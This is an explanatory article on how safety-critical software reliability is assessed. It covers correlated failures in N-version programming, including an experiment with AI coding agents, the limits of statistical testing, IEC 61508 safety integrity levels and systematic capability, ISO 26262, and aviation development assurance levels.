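Shared training or an ambiguous specification can lead two programmers to make the same mistake. Littlewood and Strigini explain that programs can also fail together without such influences, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and none of the rest. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. Two programs fail together on 1% × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in ten thousand, because both have trouble with the same hard cases. If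 their failures were independent, they would fail together on only one input in a million.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Programs written in different languages by different tools often failed on exactly the same inputs.

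Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification required the programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but this isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through them is very large, although a circle whose diameter is the distance between the outer two would contain all three.

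Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. By the standard formula, groups of independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have averaged less than one failure. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting therefore protected well against an unusually bad program but poorly against a mistake that many programs shared. Les Hatton's reanalysis of Knight and Leveson's data, quoted by Daniels and Tudor, found that voting among three programs made failures five to nine times rarer. With independent programs that each failed on 0.07% of inputs, voting would have made failures nearly 500 times rarer.

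Neither experiment could demonstrate failure rates close to those that aircraft need. In Ron and colleagues' study, 27 programs had no failures at all, but a million tests without a failure show only that a program fails on fewer than about three inputs in a million. At ten inputs a second, that would allow a failure every nine hours. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can disprove independence for fairly unreliable programs but can never establish it for extremely reliable ones. Their example uses programs that each fail once in 10⁵ hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they actually fail together once in 10⁷ hours, engineers could test for a century and probably never see it happen. They would then overestimate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

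Regulators disagree about how much weight to give separate versions. Daniels and Tudor report that EASA won't accept careful development as the only protection against a common error that could disable all of an aircraft's flight controls, and has promoted dissimilar software. The FAA disagrees, and in 2022 the two agencies were trying to agree on a common position. The experiments partly support EASA's position because voting reduced failures, but they don't justify multiplying the versions' failure rates together.

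### The table in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 doesn't require a failure rate for software, but Annex D of Part 7 gives optional guidance on deriving one for existing programs. A table in the annex lists how much failure-free use a program needs for each safety integrity level (SIL). Daniels and Tudor reproduce the table, and its figures for 95% confidence are as follows.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
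|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

All of these figures come from applying the 3/n rule to the stricter end of each range. A SIL 4 function must fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000, which 30,000 demands without a failure would confirm, but Annex D gives 300,000. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies the rule to the more lenient end, so all its figures are ten times lower.

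Ladkin and Littlewood began their work after a query from industry about the annex. Assessors had told Ladkin that many developers wanted to "put in the numbers" from their records and claim a SIL. Ladkin and Littlewood consider this wrong in most cases, because the rule holds only under strict conditions. Past and future inputs must have the same distribution. Somebody must have detected and recorded every failure, including any that another failure hid. The chance of failure must stay the same whatever the program did before.

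The last condition is hard for an operating system to satisfy. Suppose a company has logs of 100 million failure-free hours and wants to use the system for a SIL 3 function that runs continuously. By Ladkin and Littlewood's figures, 30 million hours would be enough. But the system's chance of failing within the next few microseconds isn't constant. It is very low just after startup and 100% once the system has entered a sequence of steps leading to a crash.

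The company could instead count each session, from start-up to shutdown, as a single trial. Its input would then be everything the system received during the session, in order and with its timing. Such a sequence would almost never occur twice, so nobody could show that future sessions will resemble past ones. Ladkin notes that Annex D nevertheless describes its approach as particularly appropriate for operating systems.

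Some protection systems in nuclear power plants meet the conditions much better. Each time such a system acts, it starts from the same state, takes readings over a short period, decides whether to shut down the reactor and then resets. Nothing carries over to the next demand, so each demand is a separate trial. Ladkin accepts that a program may use memory within a trial, for example to work out how quickly a temperature is rising, as long as it clears the memory afterwards.

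A contributor to the mailing-list thread *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* reported in 2022 that almost everyone agreed Annex D was inadequate, but there was much disagreement about what to add. The IEC has revised the annex for the next edition with new wording, explanations and examples on software that is "proven in use".

### Targets that testing can reach

Butler and Finelli saw only two options, both unappealing. Engineers could relax the reliability requirement to a level they could test, or give up on confirming by experiment that the software met it. The UK nuclear industry took the first option. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini described guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software had a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴, however well it was built.

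The protection system of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, needed a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷, according to Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article. If software can be relied on for no better than 10⁻⁴, separate equipment has to supply the remaining factor of 1,000, and it must not fail for the same reasons as the software. The requirement for a later reactor design, the UK EPR, was 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini found it discouraging that requirements had become a hundred times stricter while methods of confirming them had not improved to match.

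Littlewood and Strigini also objected to how others had used their 1993 paper. Some had cited it as proof that nobody could ever justify a figure better than 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any software, but the paper set no such limit. What engineers can confirm depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing they can do. Others had used the paper to defend aviation's practice of certifying software without a reliability figure, which Littlewood and Strigini had meant to criticize. If the evidence for a flight control system can't support 10⁻⁹, they want assessors to state how much confidence it does support, so that the public can decide whether to accept the risk. One option is to set a less demanding requirement for a system's first years in service and tighten it as experience accumulates.

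The case against testing is therefore much weaker for modest targets. By Ladkin and Littlewood's figures, 300 failure-free demands are enough to confirm that a function meets the SIL 2 limit, and 30 are enough for SIL 1. To justify not assigning a probability at these levels, a standard would need a reason other than testing time, such as the difficulty of knowing which inputs a system will meet. Ladkin and Littlewood think that confirming software's reliability should be routine, but knew of very few cases in which anyone had done it to assessors' satisfaction.

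*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. A standard is therefore unlikely to require quantification. Ashmore warns that engineers who do only what the standard requires may miss chances to reduce risk.

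### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and Strigini's assessor needed strong beliefs before the test, but few people can honestly say how plausible they find every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs that the evidence can support, and the calculation fills in the rest as pessimistically as those beliefs allow. Ladkin and Littlewood cite 2013 work by Strigini and Povyakalo that combines failure-free operation with evidence that a program has no faults, which allows cautious predictions from more practical amounts of testing.

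Suppose, for example, that an assessor wants to be 95% confident that a program fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. After studying how the developers built and checked it, the assessor is 90% sure that it has no faults that could make it fail, and has no opinion about how bad it would be otherwise. The most pessimistic assumption is that a faulty program fails only slightly more often than one demand in 10,000. It then misses the target but is as hard as possible to catch. If θ is the initial belief that the program has no such faults, then after n clean demands:

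Confidence = θ ÷ (θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ)

With θ at 0.9, confidence reaches 95% after about 7,500 demands, a quarter of the number the 3/n rule requires. The table shows the effect of other starting beliefs.

| Initial belief that the program has no faults | Clean demands needed for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,400 |
| 50% | 29,400 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

The calculation works only if the assessor's belief is about faults and not just about meeting the target. Suppose the assessor could say only that the program has a 90% chance of meeting a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. The most pessimistic assumption would be that the program fails at exactly that rate if it meets the target and only slightly more often if it doesn't. Testing can't distinguish these two cases, so the confidence would stay at 90% however long the test went on.

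An assessor therefore needs good grounds for believing that a program has no faults, which rigorous development may or may not provide. Mathematical proof is one possible source, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof can contain errors and that it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

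The method also helps little with the strictest targets. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the program has no faults still needs about 750 million failure-free hours to reach 95% confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the assessor's confidence would still be 0.9 to six decimal places.

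## Systematic capability in IEC 61508

Under IEC 61508, the manufacturer of each part of a safety system gives it a systematic capability (SC) rating from SC 1 to SC 4, and an independent assessor checks the evidence. The rating limits the safety integrity level (SIL) that can be claimed for a function using the part. The standard doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability that a program has no faults.

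### The four SIL bands

A SIL applies to a safety function, such as closing a valve when pressure gets too high, and not to a single device. Engineers choose the SIL by comparing the existing risk with the risk they can tolerate. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) illustrates SIL 2 with the example of a pressurized tank. If the pressure rises dangerously once a year and the function fails on one demand in 200, the tank goes unprotected about once in 200 years.

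| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in accident rate | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The on-demand and hourly figures for each level differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year.

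Some safety functions fall outside the SIL bands. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, credits the software engineer Martyn Thomas with the example of a function that may fail dangerously once in 10,000 hours. Even SIL 1 requires a rate ten times lower, so this function has no SIL and its developers get no guidance on which techniques to use, although people may depend on it just as much. The standard also doesn't allow claims of a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Lundteigen reports that some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic, though many railway signalling functions have it.

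### Three tests for one function

According to the equipment maker ABB, a function must satisfy IEC 61508 on its calculated failure measure, hardware architecture and systematic capability. Its SIL is the lowest of the three results, so a function can meet its numeric target and still fall short of its required SIL.

For the failure measure, engineers add up the figures for the sensor, logic unit and valve and compare the total with the band.

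The architectural constraints set a minimum number of spare devices. Lundteigen calls them "brake pads" on trust in the calculation, because optimistic failure rates can make a design with too few devices look adequate. The minimum depends partly on whether a device is simple or complex, because engineers know how a plain valve fails but may not know every way a device with a processor can fail. It also depends on the safe failure fraction, the share of a device's failures that either leave it in a safe state or trigger its own diagnostics. The table shows the highest SIL that each arrangement can support.

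| Safe failure fraction | Simple device, no spare | Simple device, one spare | Complex device, no spare | Complex device, one spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | Not allowed | SIL 1 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| Above 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

Every element of a safety function normally needs a systematic capability (SC) rating at least as high as the function's SIL. An element is any part of the system with its own role, such as a sensor or a program.

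Reeve's position sensor passes two of these tests for SIL 2 and fails the other. Its probability of failure on demand, 0.0094, is just inside the SIL 2 band, and it is rated SC 2. But about 2.1 of its 8.1 expected failures per million hours are dangerous and undetected, which gives a safe failure fraction of 74%. A complex device with that fraction can support only SIL 1 when used alone. A second sensor would raise the architectural limit to SIL 2.

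Reeve suggests that designers check the architecture and the SC ratings first and calculate the failure probability last. This order saves work, because a design that fails either of the first two checks is unacceptable however low its failure probability is.

### Three routes to an SC rating

Part 4 of the standard defines systematic capability as a measure, from SC 1 to SC 4, of confidence that an element's systematic safety integrity meets the requirements of a specified SIL. Systematic safety integrity is the part of an element's dependability that concerns systematic failures. Under this definition, the rating covers only the function that the manufacturer specifies, and it holds only if users follow the element's safety manual. For example, nobody has assessed the digital communications of Reeve's position sensor for safety use, according to its data sheet, so a plant that reads the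 sensor through its digital link can't rely on the SC 2 rating.

A manufacturer can justify a rating in three ways:

- **Route 1S** is compliance with the standard's lifecycle requirements.
- **Route 2S** is evidence that the element is proven in use.
- **Route 3S** is an assessment of existing software that its developers didn't build to the standard.

Under Route 1S, software developers write safety requirements, design the program, divide it into modules and write the code. They then test the modules separately, together and on the hardware. After each stage, somebody checks the result against what the previous stage specified. Reeve recommends recording who makes each check, when, how and what counts as a pass. Developers must also guard against mistakes that these tests and checks miss, for example with program sequence monitoring, which detects when a program stops running its steps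 in the expected order.

Only Route 2S relies mainly on the element's operating record. Manufacturers can make a similar claim about hardware, but Lundteigen finds no agreement on how much experience that claim requires. She reports that the certification company exida suggests 30 million hours across at least ten applications. A fleet of 1,000 devices would accumulate those hours in 3.4 years. By the 3/n rule, that many hours without a failure would confirm a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the strict end of the SIL 2 band. A software update can invalidate the record, and any statistical claim about software must also meet the conditions that cause major problems for Annex D of Part 7.

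Route 3S might suit a commercial operating system. Its developers may have worked carefully without following IEC 61508, so an assessor examines the requirements, design documents and test results afterwards. The assessor also checks whether functions the new system doesn't need could interfere with the ones it needs.

### How the tables grade techniques

Tables in Parts 2 and 3 list techniques for each stage of development and grade them by SIL. Lundteigen explains the grades as follows:

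- **Mandatory (M):** developers must use the technique.
- **Highly recommended (HR):** developers who leave it out must explain why.
- **Recommended (R):** developers can choose a comparable technique without explaining.
- **No recommendation (–):** the standard takes no position for or against it.
- **Not recommended (NR):** developers who use it should justify doing so.

The rows below come from Part 3, which covers software, and from the Part 2 table on validating the complete system.

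| Technique | Part | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly typed programming language | 3 | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Restricted subset of the language | 3 | – | – | HR | HR |
| Formal proof | 3 | – | R | R | HR |
| Project management | 2 | M | M | M | M |
| Statistical testing | 2 | – | – | R | R |
| Static analysis and failure analysis | 2 | R | R | NR | NR |
| Field experience | 2 | R | R | R | NR |

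In a strongly typed language, the compiler can catch mistakes such as passing text to a calculation that requires a number. A restricted subset of a language leaves out features that cause errors or make a program hard to analyse.

A technique can get an NR ("not recommended") grade without being harmful. Static analysis, which examines a design without running it, becomes NR at SIL 3 when developers combine it only with failure analysis. The same table recommends a combination that adds dynamic analysis, in which developers run the system. Part 3 gives an NR grade to correcting faults with artificial intelligence from SIL 2 upwards.

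Part 2 also grades how thoroughly developers must apply a technique. Documentation, for example, is mandatory at every SIL, but the required effectiveness is low at SIL 1 and 2, medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. Block diagrams and written descriptions are enough for low effectiveness. High effectiveness requires consistent layouts across the organisation, checklists of contents and formal control of changes.

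Part 3 gives developers some freedom to depart from the techniques in its tables. Omron's *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended* explains that developers must select techniques appropriate to the SIL. They can use alternatives that "meet the spirit" of the standard if the assessor finds them suitable, according to The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors and developers.

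Many engineers encounter the tables as rules in a product's safety manual. Lundteigen describes an ABB safety controller that engineers can program with diagrams of linked logic blocks for functions up to SIL 3, but with charts of sequential steps only up to SIL 2. If an engineer breaks certain rules, the programming tool will not load the program onto the controller.

### Properties and rigour in Annex C

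Two teams can use the same technique with very different results. One might test a program by trying whatever inputs come to mind, while the other measures which parts of the code its tests have exercised and continues until it has covered them all. The second team gets much better evidence from its testing.

Annex C of Part 3 addresses this by listing the properties that each stage of development should achieve. For the design of the software's architecture, these include freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. The annex then grades how strongly a technique can show that the software has such a property:

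- **R1:** there are few or no objective criteria for success, as when testers rely on judgement.
- **R2:** objective criteria give a high level of confidence, as when testers measure coverage.
- **R3:** systematic reasoning shows that the software has the property, as in a formal proof.

The table combines the minimum rigour that Annex C recommends with the standard's minimum independence for assessors, both as reproduced by the 61508 Association. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the choice between two kinds of assessor depends on the project.

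| SIL | Minimum rigour | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 | A separate person |
| 2 | R1 | A separate person or department |
| 3 | R2 where available | A separate department or organisation |
| 4 | The highest available | A separate organisation |

Annex C is only guidance and warns against applying its contents mechanically, because properties can conflict. For example, code that checks for unexpected inputs makes a program more robust but less simple. Based on experience, the 61508 Association decided that assessors could use the Association's own guide at SIL 3, under conditions that include outside oversight of the assessors. It doesn't yet consider the guide ready for SIL 4.

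### A sensor, a logic solver and a valve

Suppose a plant needs a SIL 3 function to close a valve when pressure rises. The table gives invented figures for the function's sensor, valve and logic solver, which is usually a small industrial computer.

| | Sensor | Logic solver | Valve | Whole function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure on demand | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0008 (SIL 3) |
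| Highest SIL for the architecture | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 3 |
| Systematic capability | SC 2 | SC 3 | SC 3 | SC 2 (SIL 2) |

The function is limited to SIL 2. Its calculated probability of failure and its architecture both meet SIL 3, but the sensor's makers have shown only enough rigour for SIL 2. If they made the sensor's hardware ten times more reliable, the function's probability of failure would fall to 0.00062, but the limit would still be SIL 2.

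Unlike failure probabilities, SC ratings are not added together across elements. If the function relied on 50 elements rated SC 3, it would still pass the SC test for SIL 3, although 50 designs are more likely than three to contain a serious mistake. The calculated hardware failure probability would reflect the larger number of elements. Ladkin borrows an example from the engineer Derek Fowler, in which an air traffic control system has about 100 subsystems. Even if each achieved a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the lowest the standard recognises, the whole system's rate would be 10⁻⁷, which is only a SIL 2 figure.

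### Combining two SC 2 elements

The plant could buy an SC 3 sensor or add a second SC 2 sensor. Under the standard's rule for combinations, two sufficiently independent elements rated SC N can together support SC N+1. Two suitable SC 2 sensors, either of which can close the valve, therefore count as SC 3, and the plant can claim SIL 3 for the function.

Combining elements can raise the systematic capability by only one level, however many elements are used, so three SC 2 sensors support only SC 3. If the ratings differ, designers start from the lowest, so an SC 1 sensor paired with an SC 2 sensor supports only SC 2. According to Microchip's *Rationale*, designers also can't apply the rule repeatedly, for example by grouping four SC 2 sensors into two SC 3 pairs and then counting the pairs together as SC 4.

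The rule for hardware architecture gives more credit for redundancy. In one of Reeve's examples, a subsystem has three redundant devices, and the best of them supports SIL 2 alone. The subsystem can lose two devices and still work, so the architectural limit rises two levels to SIL 4. The devices' lowest SC rating is SC 2, which rises only to SC 3, so the subsystem can support no more than SIL 3. The stricter rule for systematic capability makes sense because the devices may share a design mistake.

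The gain also depends on which combinations of faults can make the function fail. *HFT and systematic capability in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511* (Ricque, 2013) quotes the matching clause in IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard. Under that clause, a systematic fault in one device must not defeat the function unless the other device also has a systematic fault. In a reply that Ricque reproduces, Matthew Squair asked whether the second fault must be independent of the first, since he thought the clause would make little sense otherwise.

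IEC 61508 explicitly requires independence between elements. Reeve notes that designers must justify this independence with an analysis of common-cause failures whose depth matches the SIL. One way to achieve independence is functional diversity, in which the elements do the same job by different methods. For example, a plant could measure a tank's level with a radar sensor at the top and a pressure sensor at the bottom. The analysis must also cover shared causes of failure outside the sensors, such as a common power supply.

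The extra level is harder to justify for identical devices. Kenexis' *Systematic Safety Integrity* sets out an argument that they can receive it if their makers have taken enough measures to avoid and control systematic faults. Such measures make a design mistake less likely, but any mistake that remains is in both devices. Better development is a reason to rate each device higher, but the extra level for a pair is meant to reflect the protection one device gives when the other fails.

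The credit for a pair is usually smaller than multiplying the failure probabilities would give. If two sensors each fail on one demand in 100 and fail independently, both fail on one demand in 10,000. The credit only moves the pair from the SIL 2 limit to the SIL 3 limit, which is one failure in 1,000 demands, as if the second sensor failed on a tenth of the demands where the first failed. The comparison is loose because an SC rating isn't a failure probability. Still, in Hatton's reanalysis of Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting made failures five to nine times rarer, so even a tenfold credit could be slightly optimistic for software.

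### A numeric level for software without a number

A SIL's numeric limit applies to the whole function, but the calculation used to check compliance excludes software. IEC describes the worked calculations in Part 6 as covering hardware failures and hardware-related common causes. For software, Part 6 gives examples of how to apply the technique tables at SIL 2 and SIL 3.

Lundteigen argues that the SIL and the failure probability have different purposes. A failure probability doesn't help an engineer choose a programming language or decide how to organise a review, so the SIL provides a scale of effort for these decisions. This effort is supposed to keep the effect of systematic failures negligible compared with the SIL's limit. Reeve acknowledges that assessing an SC rating takes "some qualitative judgements".

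But "negligible" is still a claim about how often the software fails. If software rated SC 3 failed on one demand in 500, the function would miss SIL 3, and the calculation wouldn't show it. The scheme works only if software that passes at each SC level fails much less often than the corresponding SIL allows.

Ladkin objected in 2008 that nobody had shown a link between a specific development technique and a specific level of software quality. Even if someone showed such a link, he saw no reason why the boundaries between levels should fall at exact powers of ten. He was writing about the first edition, but the second kept the power-of-ten bands and the tables of techniques.

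Ladkin also compared the SIL 3 limit with the number of errors in real programs. Typical safety-critical code had about one error per 1,000 lines, while the British company Praxis achieved one per 25,000 by using formal methods throughout development. A 10,000-line program would have about ten errors at the typical rate and probably none at Praxis' rate. He made the worst-case assumption that any error might cause a dangerous failure, and concluded that there was a wide gap between measured software quality and SIL 3.

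However, error counts don't determine a SIL, because some faults almost never cause a failure. Suppose that each of the ten errors causes a dangerous failure once in 5,000 years, like the rare faults in the study that Littlewood and Strigini cite. Together they cause about 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is within the SIL 2 band. If one of them instead caused a failure every ten years, the rate would exceed 10⁻⁵ and the program would miss even SIL 1. A technique that finds nine of the ten errors could still miss that one and leave the program short of SIL 1.

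Ladkin proposed instead that developers choose their own techniques but be required to provide good evidence of the result. He recognised that the limits on testing constrain this approach. Those limits matter much less at SIL 1 and SIL 2, yet Part 2's validation table recommends statistical testing only at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

By 2020 Ladkin considered the general idea of systematic capability "sort of right". In the exchange that Olwen quotes, he accepted that code deserves more trust if its developers have used verified compilers and SPARK, a programming language designed for formal checking. He complained that the standard handles SC in a "check-boxy" way, recording whether developers used formal methods but not how, why or for what. Olwen replied that the treatment was "fudged". Annex C partly answers Ladkin's complaint by grading the evidence a technique provides, but developers don't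 have to follow the annex.

Many of the techniques listed in Part 7 are also outdated, according to *ISO 61508 Development* (2024), a set of lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh. Developers are free to use newer ones, but Ladkin notes that the UK's Health and Safety Executive often uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a company has met its legal duty to reduce risk. A company that uses the listed techniques therefore has less to explain if something goes wrong.

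### The equivalent levels for cars

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. It sets numeric targets for random hardware failures, such as fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour for an ASIL D goal. It has no such target for systematic failures. Developers address these with methods that the standard recommends more or less strongly depending on the ASIL.

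ISO 26262's counterpart to the IEC 61508 rule for combining elements is decomposition. Microchip's *System Design Approach* quotes the definition, in which engineers divide redundant safety requirements among sufficiently independent elements so that each element can have a lower ASIL. For example, an ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements. Engineers start from the level that the whole function needs and work down, whereas in IEC 61508 they start from the elements' ratings and work up. The numeric hardware target for the whole function stays the same, so decomposition reduces only the rigour of development. Civil aviation allows a similar reduction for independent elements.

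### The third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. Consultation on a draft of Part 3 ended on 16 May 2025 (IEC, 2025), and IEC registered the final draft on 1 June 2026. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) still lists the draft as in development, so the 2010 edition remains current. Parts 1 and 2 are at the same stage.

All three parts distinguish the SIL that a function requires from the SC that an element achieves. People easily confuse the two when a supplier advertises a "SIL 2 sensor", because the sensor may support SIL 2 in one design and only SIL 1 in another.

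IEC (2026) reports that Part 1 has more detailed requirements for people's competence and new requirements for the independence of those who check the work. Part 1 also clarifies how artificial intelligence fits within the standard's scope. IEC (2026) also lists new requirements in Part 2 on common-cause failures, which are directly relevant to claims that two elements are independent. Part 3 adds requirements for software development tools and for regression testing, in which developers repeat earlier tests after changing a program. It also incorporates a 2016 supplement on reusing existing software and extends those rules to SC 3 and SC 4.

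## Development assurance levels in aviation

A safety integrity level covers both a numeric limit and a grade of rigour, so people easily confuse the two. Civil aviation keeps them separate. Engineers decide how severe a failure condition would be. The severity determines a quantitative safety objective, the highest acceptable average probability of that condition. It also determines a development assurance level (DAL), a grade of rigour from A, the strictest, to E. Engineers check hardware failures against the probability and software against the level. DO-178C calls the DAL a "software level".

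Ground spoilers, for example, are panels on top of the wings that rise after landing and destroy lift, so that the aircraft's weight rests on its wheels and the brakes can grip. In a hypothetical aircraft, a computer raises the panels when it detects weight on the wheels on either side and the pilots have set the engines to idle.

### From severity to a probability and a level

The manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which experienced engineers work out what would happen to the aircraft if each function stopped working or did the wrong thing. They can do this before any software is written, because the effect on the aircraft doesn't depend on what is inside the computer. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind. Its software may be complicated, but it can fail in only a few ways that matter to pilots: it can give false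 alerts, give misleading information or stop predicting.

The spoiler function has at least two failure conditions. If the panels stay down after landing, the aircraft needs more runway. If they rise during take-off or in flight close to the ground, the aircraft could lose the lift it needs and crash. Rushby notes that malfunctions and unintended actions are often more serious than the loss of a function. Suppose the engineers class the first condition as major and the second as catastrophic. Australia's defence aviation regulator, DASA, bases the DAL on the worst credible failure condition, so the software that commands the panels starts at Level A.

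| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the pilots | 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly more work for the pilots, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Pilots too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
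| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |

The average probability is the number of times engineers expect the condition to occur over the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the hours those aircraft will fly. The limits are approximate, and the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. It requires no calculation for minor conditions, and a good service record with similar equipment is usually enough for major ones.

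### Checking the hardware

Because the FAA doesn't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, the spoiler designers add a valve that keeps hydraulic pressure from reaching the panels in flight. The panels can now rise in flight only if two hardware failures coincide: the valve sticks open, and the computer's output circuit sends a false command.

Nobody notices a stuck-open valve until the false command arrives, so the valve could stay broken for many flights. The FAA accepts such a hidden failure if its rate multiplied by the time between checks is no more than 1 in 1,000. A valve that sticks open once in 100,000 hours would need a check every 100 hours:

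10⁻⁵ per hour × 100 hours = 10⁻³

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ per hour = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The output circuit can then send a false command at most about once in a million hours. If it sent one every 100,000 hours, mechanics would have to check the valve every 10 hours instead. Before relying on either arrangement, the manufacturer must show that it would be impractical to add either another layer of protection or a monitor that detects the stuck valve.

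This calculation needs failure rates, which engineers often have to estimate cautiously. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they list the ways each part can fail and trace the consequences. The FAA considers this impractical for every part of a modern microcircuit, so engineers usually analyse what the circuit does as a whole. They can make up for the lost detail with pessimistic assumptions, for example that every failure of the output circuit raises the panels. The FAA also acknowledges that component failure data are not usually precise enough for accurate estimates.

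The limit of 10⁻⁹ is itself a rough figure. Rushby's fleet calculation is one way to derive it, but the FAA traces its history to Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved onerous, so they assumed that there were no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

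10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The British regulators meant this figure for "statistically controllable" failures, and the FAA still restricts its probability figures to such causes. These include the wear of a valve at a known rate but not programming mistakes. The FAA also warns that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure condition can happen.

### Development errors in the FAA's guidance

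The FAA's reason for leaving software out of the probability calculation has changed. Its *System Design Analysis* (1982) said that the growing use of digital electronics had drawn attention to errors in specifications and designs, particularly in computer programs. Neither the agency nor the industry had found a valid way to calculate how likely such errors were. The FAA therefore told manufacturers to follow DO-178, which RTCA published that year, for software in any function that mattered to safety.

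When the FAA revised this guidance in 1988, it said that engineers could not feasibly assess how many software errors remained after development and testing, or of what kinds. It also told engineers to ignore the software's complexity when deciding whether a system was complex enough to need a structured analysis, because DO-178A already controlled the software.

The 2024 edition extends the argument from programs to whole systems. An advisory group had warned in 1998 that methods suited to simple equipment might miss problems in highly integrated systems, where one computer can serve many functions. The FAA now applies development assurance to mistakes in requirements, design and implementation wherever they occur, because it considers testing every state of a complex system impossible or impractical. It refers manufacturers to ARP4754 for the aircraft and its systems, DO-178 for software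 and DO-254 for complex electronic hardware, such as custom chips.

All three explanations are about what engineers can measure, and they could all be true even if software errors do have probabilities. The 1982 wording also allows that a valid method may be developed later.

The FAA expects manufacturers to combine calculation with engineering judgement. Calculation alone generally cannot show that a catastrophic condition is "extremely improbable", because the analysis has too many uncertainties. A purely qualitative argument can be enough for simple, conventional equipment with a good record. For the spoilers, the manufacturer would need the hardware calculation, an argument that the valve and the command circuit are independent, and evidence of how the developers built the software.

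### From requirements to code

Safety analysts break an aircraft down into systems and smaller parts until they reach components whose internal design they no longer analyse for safety. Rushby explains that they then set requirements for each component and rely on its developers to implement them correctly. DO-178C covers this implementation step for software. ARP4754B covers the system-level work that comes before it, so *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (Grazebrook, 2025), a mailing-list post from Airbus, advises engineers to consider the two together.

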